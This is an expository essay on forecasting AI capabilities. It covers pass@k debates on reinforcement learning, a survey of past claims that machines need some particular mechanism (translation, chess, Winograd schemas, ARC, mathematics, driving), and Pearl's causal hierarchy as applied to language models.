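*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) describes a way to predict when an ability will emerge, using models that still lack it. Fine-tuning models on examples of a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and the amount of fine-tuning data determined how far the point of emergence moved. A forecaster can therefore fine-tune today's models on different amounts of data, see where the ability appears each time, and extrapolate to where it would appear without fine-tuning.

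This approach is clever, but it requires someone to name the ability in advance and to have both a test and training examples for it. Researchers could use it to predict that models will soon solve a known kind of mathematics problem, but not to predict an ability that nobody had thought to test. It would also be harder to apply to long-term planning, because examples of good month-long plans are much scarcer than examples of solved equations.

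### What reinforcement learning adds

Abilities can also appear after pretraining, when a developer rewards a model for correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether this reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes the model use existing ones more reliably. Most compare the trained model with the base model, the same network before this training, using a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem at k if at least one of its k attempts is correct, so pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy and pass@256 measures whether the model can solve the problem even occasionally.

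Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A. The base model's chance of failing B every time is 0.98<sup>256</sup>, or about 0.6%.

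*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in practice. It compared base and trained versions of models, mainly Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights released in 2024, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. For mathematics, both versions got the same prompt without worked examples. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

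A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved, and the trained model had done so for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because code has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

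They concluded that the base model limits what training with rewards alone can achieve. A 7-billion-weight model that learned from solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model however many attempts the two were given, so the limit does not come from the architecture.

Part of the reason is how the training works. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model makes eight attempts at a problem and all of them fail, every reward is 0, so each attempt's reward equals the group average. The rewards then give the training procedure nothing to reinforce, so the model learns least from the problems that are too hard for it to solve.

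Cai and colleagues tried to get around this in five models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They gave each model 256 attempts at each problem to find those it solved rarely or never, then selected ten of each kind near the edge of its ability. They fine-tuned the model on worked solutions written by a teacher, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This shows that training can extend the limit, but the teacher's solutions added outside material, so the gain may not come from rewards alone.

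Longer training is the other proposed remedy. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* describes the company's earlier method, Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which trained models for many more steps and, according to NVIDIA, expanded the range of problems they could solve. After thousands of steps, the gains shrank and performance sometimes began to fall. If NVIDIA is right, the limit that Yue and colleagues found came partly from stopping training early, though NVIDIA is evaluating its own method.

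*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how rewards could produce something new. A model can practise small steps that it already sometimes gets right, and as these become reliable, they combine into long solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the proof about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost never be enough. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 95%, the model completes the proof in 36% of its attempts.

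The arithmetic is the same as for the 20-token command, and it shows that part of the dispute is about words. The model has gained a new ability if judged by pass@256, but has only become more reliable if judged by single steps. The difference hardly matters to the travel company, and either way the proof is a counterexample to the claim that a system can never do something.

But exaggerating the base model's behaviour is not enough to get the same result. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They first tried a sampling method that makes likely answers even likelier, so that an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. It brought no consistent gain on these problems.

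They then let the base model write but replaced its next token with the trained model's whenever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% by itself. Rules that inserted words such as "Wait" at fixed points did not recover the rest. The base model could evidently do most of the work but failed to make a small number of good decisions about how to proceed.

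The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so training had suppressed some useful variety. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one approach, and it stops using the rarer approach that would have worked.

Yue and colleagues, and researchers who agree with them, have shown that much of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning is reliability, and that the training can destroy solutions the base model had. Their opponents have shown that this is not a fixed limit, although their clearest numbers depend on a teacher. Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 32 billion weights solving self-contained problems, so it is a poor guide to agents that act, see what happens and act again. Yue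 and colleagues themselves suggest that training of this kind might produce new abilities.

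## Past claims that a capability required a particular mechanism

Arguments that machines lack the mechanism a capability requires are much older than computers. In 1637, René Descartes accepted that someone might build a machine that uttered words, even in response to a touch, but he found it inconceivable that a machine could answer sensibly whatever people said to it. He thought this required reason, which no mechanism had. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, points out that three centuries later Alan Turing also took intelligent conversation as a mark of rational thought.

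Chatbots now hold such conversations. Descartes could reply that the machines must have acquired reason, or he could admit that conversation needs only something simpler. Each later success raises the same question of whether the system has the mechanism that the critic thought necessary. If it doesn't, the capability never required that mechanism. If the system learned the mechanism in training, or engineers built it in, the critic was right about the requirement and wrong only to think that a machine could not meet it.

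### Translation and knowledge of the world

In the Georgetown experiment of 1954, a computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, and the researchers expected to solve machine translation within a few years. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought they were deluding themselves. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) uses the example "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out.

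Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same. The mathematician Warren Weaver had argued in 1949 that the words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning if one looked at enough of them. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers but not for computers. His longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), has a section against the "overestimation of statistics".

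Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself among a growing minority who were nearly certain that fully automatic translation would never come close to the quality of work by qualified human translators. He reported that some people felt the field had reached an impasse and needed a radical change of approach.

The new approach was statistical. From around 1990, programs learned from large collections of translated text, and neural networks became the dominant method in the 2010s. Researchers originally designed the transformer for translation. Today's language models correctly interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box and the pen. They use the surrounding words, as Weaver proposed, and can do so because they learned a good deal about boxes and playpens in pretraining. Bar-Hillel was therefore right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that someone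 would have to write that knowledge down for the machine.

His more modest forecast, that high-quality automatic translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future, held for decades. He also gave a good reason why early progress misleads people. If a program settles the meaning of sixteen words in a twenty-word Russian sentence but leaves three possible renderings for each of the other four, the sentence still has 81 (3⁴) possible versions. He warned of an "80% fallacy", because the last fifth of the work takes many times the effort of the first four fifths. In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had matched human translators on Chinese news. When Läubli, Sennrich and Volk then asked professional translators to compare whole documents instead of single sentences, the translators preferred the human versions.

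### Chess and search

Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Hofstadter was wrong that playing chess this well required general intelligence.

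Deep Blue used a different mechanism, search, which its engineers built in. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, also had built-in search. Rothschild cites this as evidence that neural networks may still need help from conventional computation. One could therefore replace Hofstadter's claim with a more cautious one, that strong chess requires search.

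In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tested whether strong chess play requires search. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates, of which there were about 15 billion. To play, the network rates each legal move and the program picks the highest rated, without working through the opponent's replies. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

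The network did much worse against other chess programs, with a rating of 2299. It had also learned from estimates that Stockfish produced by searching, so its training relied on the results of billions of searches. The experiment shows that a player can do without explicit search during the game, but not that such a player could have been produced without search at some stage. Researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside another chess network.

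### Common sense in a sentence

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed *The Winograd Schema Challenge* as an alternative to Turing's test. Each problem is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. They chose sentences for which counting how often words occur together should not help. They argued that a machine would need everyday knowledge and the ability to reason with it, and that a machine that answered correctly would almost certainly be thinking.

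At the first Winograd Schema Challenge competition, in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that three years later, several language models fine-tuned on such problems scored above 90%. Nobody had built a common-sense reasoner into these models. Davis and Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to create the challenge.

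The problems may have needed less common sense than the test's inventors expected. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" removed. People write about removing fallen trees more often than about removing roofs, so a program could guess correctly without imagining the scene. Trichelair and colleagues found this kind of shortcut in about one problem in seven. Sakaguchi and colleagues then built *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of 44,000 problems, and used software to filter out those with word associations that gave away the answer. A model that scored 90% on the original challenge got 79% on the new set, compared with 94% for people. Weaknesses in the original test therefore explain part of the early scores, though later models closed much of the gap with people on the new set.

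Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a simpler example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. He thought a model would need sensory experience, such as watching video.

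GPT-3.5, which was trained on text and computer code, could answer the question by the end of that year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) cites LeCun's prediction as an example of experts underestimating language models. LeCun was probably right that few people write down the general rule, but a network can pick it up by learning to predict what people write about cups on trays and luggage on trolleys.

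Once LeCun's example became famous, its answer was widely available online, so a fair test needs a new example. In 2024 Rothschild asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It was his first attempt at such a question, and he presents the answer as an illustration of the model's skill rather than as experimental evidence. GPT-4o had also learned from images, so it is a poor test of what a model can learn from text alone. LeCun's broader view, that text gives only a shallow grasp of the physical world, is much harder to refute than his example.

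### Systematic thought

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this systematicity and took it as evidence that the mind combines symbols according to rules. A mind built this way that can form one of these thoughts can automatically form the other, because both use the same symbols in different roles. A neural network that learns associations might handle only one. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a network that was always systematic, but said it would merely be a way of running a symbolic system.

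Rothschild quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why neural networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. In 2010 the philosopher Richard Samuels found no remotely plausible account of human reasoning in terms of neural networks.

The first good experiments supported the critics. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older architecture than the transformer, to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When Lake and Baroni divided about 20,000 commands at random between training and testing, the networks got more than 99% of the test commands right. In another version, the training commands used "jump" only by itself but combined the other verbs in many ways. A child who knows "jump" and "walk twice" can follow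 "jump twice", but the networks got only about 1% of the new "jump" commands right.

Five years later Lake and Baroni reported a different result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They used an ordinary transformer but changed its training, replacing a single language with a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented words and rules. In one, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. Because the meanings changed from one puzzle to the next, the network had to work them out from a few examples each time. On new puzzles it gave the expected answer about 82% of the time, compared with 81% for people. It also solved the "jump" problem almost perfectly, but failed on commands that called for longer sequences of actions than those in its training.

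Lake and Baroni added no symbolic component, so a neural network can learn to behave systematically, at least on puzzles like these, with the right kind of practice. It is less clear whether this refutes Fodor and Pylyshyn, who could call the transformer a symbolic system running on a network, since it may have learned to do internally what symbols and rules do.

Rothschild suggests that developers supplied the symbols when they chose text as the training data. He argues that AI systems reason well across many subjects only if they have learned a great deal of natural language, which is a system of symbols. Language leaves out almost everything that does not matter, so the whole text of *War and Peace* takes up only slightly more space than thirty seconds of poor-quality video, which is about 2.5 megabytes. On this view, critics who said that networks needed symbols were partly right.

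### Puzzles and program search

François Chollet published the first set of ARC puzzles, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, with *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Chollet thought that deep learning mostly interpolates between its training examples, and that a truly new task therefore needs a different method. He favoured searching through possible programs for one that fits the task's examples.

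For five years the results fitted his view. The winner of a 2020 competition used program search and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, while GPT-3 solved none when researchers asked it directly for the answers. By 2024 GPT-4o had reached only about 5%. That June the researcher Ryan Greenblatt built a search around GPT-4o. He had it write roughly 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, kept those that reproduced the examples, and got 50% on a public set of puzzles.

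In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason in writing, scored 75.7% on ARC Prize's semi-private set, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Chollet suggested that o3 was searching through possible chains of thought, which he regarded as programs written in ordinary language. OpenAI's researchers described their reasoning models as language models with more reinforcement learning. Both descriptions could be true, but if writing out reasoning counts as program search, the claim that ARC requires program search rules out very little.

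Scores have continued to rise. In 2026 ARC Prize verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original puzzles and 77% on the harder second set, and GPT-6 Astra has since made large gains on the interactive third set. Chollet was right about models that answer immediately, and right that models needed computation at test time, but that computation did not have to be a search that someone had programmed.

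### Mathematics in ordinary language

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days. Google DeepMind explained that models working in natural language can produce steps that look plausible but are wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the result as support for his view that neural networks need symbolic components. That summer, Rothschild listed mathematics and long arguments among the things language models did badly.

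A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English, without a proof checker, within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, records that Harmonic's Aristotle also reached gold in 2025 and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver, both using Lean. A formal checker clearly helps with olympiad mathematics, but models can solve the problems without one.

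A later case comes from research mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, would, if true, tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that in August 2026 Claude had made progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had developed with Claude.

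The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages had then accepted the proof. The declaration covers the classical hypothesis, not the more general version Alpöge also claims to have proved.

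Many mathematicians had assumed that a proof would require new theories, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. James Maynard of Oxford says it is too early to tell how much of the AI proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. His colleague Jonathan Keating thinks its ingredients look completely different at first glance from those of OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. That proof came with a 199-page explanation in words and equations, in which mathematicians found many familiar ideas that nobody had put together before.

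The November result is poor evidence that ordinary language is enough for research mathematics, because the published proof is in Lean. Claude also had human help. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics.

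### Claims that held and a capability that came late

The perceptron, a neural network from the 1950s, outputs yes if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights have severe limits. In the simplest case, such a network cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, the rule that governs a staircase light that is lit when exactly one of its two switches is up.

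An input is 1 if its switch is up and 0 if it is down. The weights are *a* and *b*, and the threshold is *t*. With both switches down, the sum is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* cannot be negative. With only one switch up, the answer must be yes, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron also outputs yes when both switches are up, although the correct answer is no. Training cannot fix this, because any weights and threshold that get the other three cases right get this one wrong.

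A hidden layer between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One hidden unit detects whether at least one switch is up, a second detects whether both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert's proof still holds, and engineers met the requirement by adding a hidden layer. In the same book, Minsky and Papert suspected, wrongly, that networks with more layers would prove "sterile" too, though they asked other researchers to check. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to train hidden layers, and nearly every neural network in use today has them.

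The children's game Nim depends on the same kind of calculation. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the rows contain 3, 4 and 5 matches, which in binary are 011, 100 and 101. The winning strategy is to leave an even number of 1s in every column. Only the middle column has an odd number, so the right move is to take two matches from the first row, which leaves 001, 100 and 101. Positions that differ by a single match may need quite different moves.

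Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes research by Bei Zhou and Søren Riis, who trained agents to play Nim against themselves in the style of AlphaZero. The agents could do well on small boards, but even after heavy training they missed winning moves, and their predictions came close to random as the boards grew. Riis suggests that the agents may need methods that capture abstract structure. The university adds that the findings do not diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

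This claim holds for the agents that Zhou and Riis tested, but it is weaker than Minsky and Papert's because it rests on failed training rather than a proof. A network with hidden layers can represent the even-or-odd rule, but the agents did not find it by playing. This particular gap is also easy to fix, since a programmer or a coding agent could write a perfect Nim player in a few lines.

Forecasts about self-driving cars were at first too pessimistic and later too optimistic. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that a left turn against oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine finding rules to reproduce a driver's behaviour. In 2010, Google revealed that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people on board who could take over. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would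 be able to use such cars within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, and by April 2025 it was providing over 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities. Its cars learned much of their driving from data, so they did not need the complete set of rules that Levy and Murnane had in mind. But Waymo also equipped them with laser sensors and detailed maps, and its remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck.

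The delay is an example of Bar-Hillel's 80% fallacy. Suppose a car needs a person to intervene once every 1,000 miles on average. It completes a 20-mile demonstration without help about 98% of the time, so it looks nearly finished. But an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to intervene about once a month.

| Claim | Mechanism said to be required | What happened | Where the mechanism was |
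|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | Knowledge of the world | Language models translate his example | Learned from text |
| Unbeatable chess (Hofstadter, 1979) | General intelligence | Deep Blue won in 1997 | Absent, but engineers built in search |
| Strong chess after Deep Blue | Search | A network reached grandmaster level in 2024 | Absent during play, but used to make the training data |
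| Winograd schemas (Levesque and colleagues, 2012) | Common-sense reasoning | Models passed 90% by 2019 | Perhaps partly learned, and partly unnecessary for the test |
| Systematic thought (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) | Symbols and rules | A transformer matched people in 2023 | Possibly learned |
| Object on a moving table (LeCun, 2022) | Sensory experience | GPT-3.5 answered correctly | Absent |
| ARC puzzles (Chollet, 2019) | Program search | 98% on the first set by 2026 | Disputed, because written reasoning may count as search |
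| Olympiad proofs (2024) | Formal proof checker | Gold medal scores without one in 2025 | Absent |
| Riemann hypothesis | New theories | Proved in November 2026 | Unknown |
| Driving in traffic (Levy and Murnane, 2004) | Complete rules for driving | Driverless taxis from 2020 | Absent, but engineers built in maps and extra sensors |
| Exclusive choice (Minsky and Papert, 1969) | Hidden layers | The claim held | Built in later |
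| Nim by self-play (Zhou and Riis, 2026) | Abstract representation | The agents still fail on large boards | Not yet supplied |

### Whether past failures predict future ones

People who expect AI to keep improving often respond to a new claim that AI cannot do something by listing earlier claims that they say proved wrong. This argument is reasonable if the earlier claims are a fair sample and did prove wrong, but neither is certain.

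The sample is not random. People enjoy retelling stories in which an expert said a machine would never do something and was proved wrong, but they almost never mention limits that remain. Suppose critics have made 100 such claims, of which 30 failed and 70 held. If people remember half of the claims that failed and one in twenty of those that held, they will remember about 15 failures and three or four claims that held. Someone who counted only the remembered claims would conclude that about 80% of them fail, when the true figure is 30%.

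A second bias works in the other direction, because a claim that something will never happen can be refuted at any time but can't be confirmed without a proof. Some of the 70 claims that have held may therefore still fail. Optimists have a poor record too. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. Past failures therefore don't justify dismissing only the critics.

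It can also be hard to say whether a claim failed, because people change the definitions. After Deep Blue's victory, many people decided that chess had never required much intelligence. Something similar may be happening in mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". According to the newspaper, mathematicians want to understand why a statement is true, and it is unclear whether AI can build the theories that provide such understanding. Mathematicians valued explanations long before Claude proved anything, so this standard is not new, even if it sounds like moving the goalposts. A new standard is suspicious mainly when nobody had mentioned it before a machine met the old one. Defenders of AI also change definitions, for example when they call whatever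 passes a reasoning test "reasoning".

In other cases, the test was a poorer measure of the capability than people believed. Hofstadter treated unbeatable chess as a sign of general intelligence, and Levesque and his colleagues treated solving Winograd schemas as a sign of thought. Deep Blue had no general intelligence, and the first models to pass the schemas may have had little common sense. Their successes are therefore little evidence about whether machines can have these capabilities. Similarly, a model that passes a planning test by recalling published answers does not refute the claim that language models cannot plan.

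The most important objection is that engineers often added the missing mechanism, or something like it, after critics said it was needed and before the system succeeded. Deep Blue had search, Waymo's cars have detailed maps, and today's language models have chain of thought. A critic who said in 2020 that a transformer could not solve ARC puzzles in one pass may still be right, even though products built on transformers now solve nearly all of them. Whether engineers had to add a mechanism matters for judging if the present design is enough, but not for predicting if AI will do a job.

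The inference keeps some force despite these objections, because the claims had different kinds of support. Minsky and Papert had a proof, and it has held for more than half a century. The limit on tracking five cups in a single pass also rests on mathematics, although it depends on an unproved conjecture. Descartes, Bar-Hillel, LeCun, and Levy and Murnane relied mainly on being unable to see how a machine could get what it needed, and their claims did badly. Usually they had not imagined that a network would learn the missing knowledge by itself from large amounts of data. Chollet's claim and the claim about Nim fall between these two groups because they rest on experiments, and a failed experiment shows only what one way of training did not produce. A dozen cases chosen partly for their fame cannot give a reliable failure rate, but they are a good reason to distrust an impossibility claim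 whose only support is that nobody can think of a way.

A critic can avoid much of this trouble by saying in advance what would count as the required mechanism. For example, if someone claims that no language model can plan the replacement of a company's payment system because planning requires search, they should say whether the model may write out and compare several plans, and whether a scaffold may test each plan on a copy of the system. If both are allowed, a language model has access to search. If neither is, the claim may be true, but it does not apply to the coding agents that companies use.

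## Causal reasoning and the limits of observational data

Impossibility claims have held up better when they rest on a proof, and the claim that language models cannot reason about causes appears to have one. The argument starts from a theorem about what anyone can learn by watching a system without interfering with it. The theorem is sound, but it is much less clear that it applies to a model trained on text, because much text describes what happened when somebody did interfere.

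### Seeing, doing and imagining

Suppose a panel has two lamps, X and Y, that switch on or off at random once a minute. In model A, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X with probability 0.9. In model B, a hidden fair coin sets X, and Y copies the hidden coin with probability 0.9. Someone who only watches the panel cannot tell A from B, because in either model both lamps are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, and each is on alone 5% of the time.

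Now an engineer forces X on. In A, Y still copies X, so Y is on with probability 0.9. In B, Y still follows the coin, which no longer affects X, so Y is on with probability 0.5.

A structural causal model represents such wiring formally. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having four parts: background variables U, which the model does not explain; variables V, which it does explain; functions F, which compute each variable in V from other variables; and a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables. For the lamps, the background variables are the coin and a fault that occurs with probability 0.1 and makes Y do the opposite of what it should copy. Both models have the equation X = coin. Unless the fault occurs, Y equals X in model A and the coin in model B. An intervention, written do(X = 1),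 replaces the equation for X with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what one observation indicates about another, such as P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the probability that lamp Y is on in the minutes when lamp X happens to be on. Intervention concerns what follows from an action, such as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the probability that Y is on if someone turns X on. A counterfactual concerns how a particular past case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, if both lamps were on a minute ago, would Y have been off had X been off?

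Even experiments may not answer a counterfactual question. In a third model, C, Y copies X 80% of the time, is stuck on 10% of the time and is stuck off 10% of the time. Watching the lamps and forcing them on or off gives the same results for C as for A. But suppose both lamps were on. In A, the fault had not occurred, so Y would certainly have been off if X had been off. In C, there is a one-in-nine chance that Y was stuck on and would have been on even if X had been off.

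| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happens to be on. How likely is Y to be on? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Someone forces X on. How likely is Y to be on? | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both lamps were on. How likely is it that Y would have been off had X been off? | 1 | 0 | 8/9 |

Confusing the levels can be dangerous. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But doctors mostly give the drug to patients with a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. All the resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all the others who take it die. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. At the counterfactual level, about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had taken it.

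### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the lamp example is typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge at one level is not enough to answer every question at the higher levels.

M ∼<sub>i</sub> M′ means that M and M′, two models with the same observed variables, agree on every statement at level i. Level j collapses to a lower level i for a model M* if every model M with M* ∼<sub>i</sub> M also has M* ∼<sub>j</sub> M. The theorem is that the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. For the lamps, A ∼<sub>1</sub> B but not A ∼<sub>2</sub> B, and A ∼<sub>2</sub> C but not A ∼<sub>3</sub> C.

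"Almost every" here means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of showing a collapse. Exceptions are still possible. If Y copied X without error, for example, observations and experiments together would settle every counterfactual. The gap between observation and intervention, however, has no exceptions, because every model has a rival that produces the same observational data but responds differently to some intervention.

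A larger neural network does not close this gap. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that the theorem still holds for neural networks, however complex. A big enough network can represent the true causal model, but it can also represent rivals that fit the observations equally well. The limit on tracking five cups in a single pass comes from the transformer's fixed depth. This limit comes from the data, so a person who is only allowed to watch the lamps cannot tell A from B either.

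Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, because observations can reveal causes when combined with assumptions. A clinic that compares treated and untreated patients of the same age can work out what a drug does if it assumes that nothing besides age influenced both who took the drug and who recovered. Researchers can often recover part of a causal structure from observations by assuming that no two influences cancel out exactly.

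### From the theorem to language models

Pearl argued in 2018 that a system that only optimises some property of observed data remains at the level of association, whatever its training objective. He has also called large models "castles in the air". *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) was prompted by that remark and investigates whether he was right. Applied to language models, his 2018 argument is the missing-mechanism argument about causes, and the theorem supports its first premise.

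The proof is sound, but the theorem does not show that a learner needs interventions in its data, because useful assumptions can take their place. A network that tends to treat earlier events as causes of later ones will often be right, even though its data do not prove it. Xia and colleagues quote a passage in which Pearl limits his own claim to deep-learning systems that have no causal model and "use only rung-one data", meaning data from the level of association.

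The weak point is therefore the claim that text is observational data. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this claim. They argue that training data contain factual questions, such as whether 6 is divisible by 2, but not the counterfactual version that begins "Suppose 6 is a prime number", and that a model that has never seen the counterfactual version cannot generalise to it. But text does contain counterfactual reasoning. Mathematicians routinely suppose something false to refute it, and judges consider whether an accident would have happened without the driver's negligence. Models may well handle such suppositions badly, but that would have to be shown by testing them rather than inferred from the theorem.

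### Experiments reported in text

The theorem is about data that a system produces when nobody interferes with it. For the lamps, that would be a long list of which lamps were on each minute. A book about the lamps could contain this list, but it could also contain the sentence "When the engineer forced X on, Y was on only half the time." Anyone who reads that sentence can rule out model A without touching the panel. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper.

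Language models train on many descriptions of interventions, including reports of clinical trials and programmers' accounts of what happened when they changed a line of code. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), each interventional claim in scientific text makes a model more likely to produce similar claims in similar contexts. These claims tend to match real causes because their writers understood the subject.

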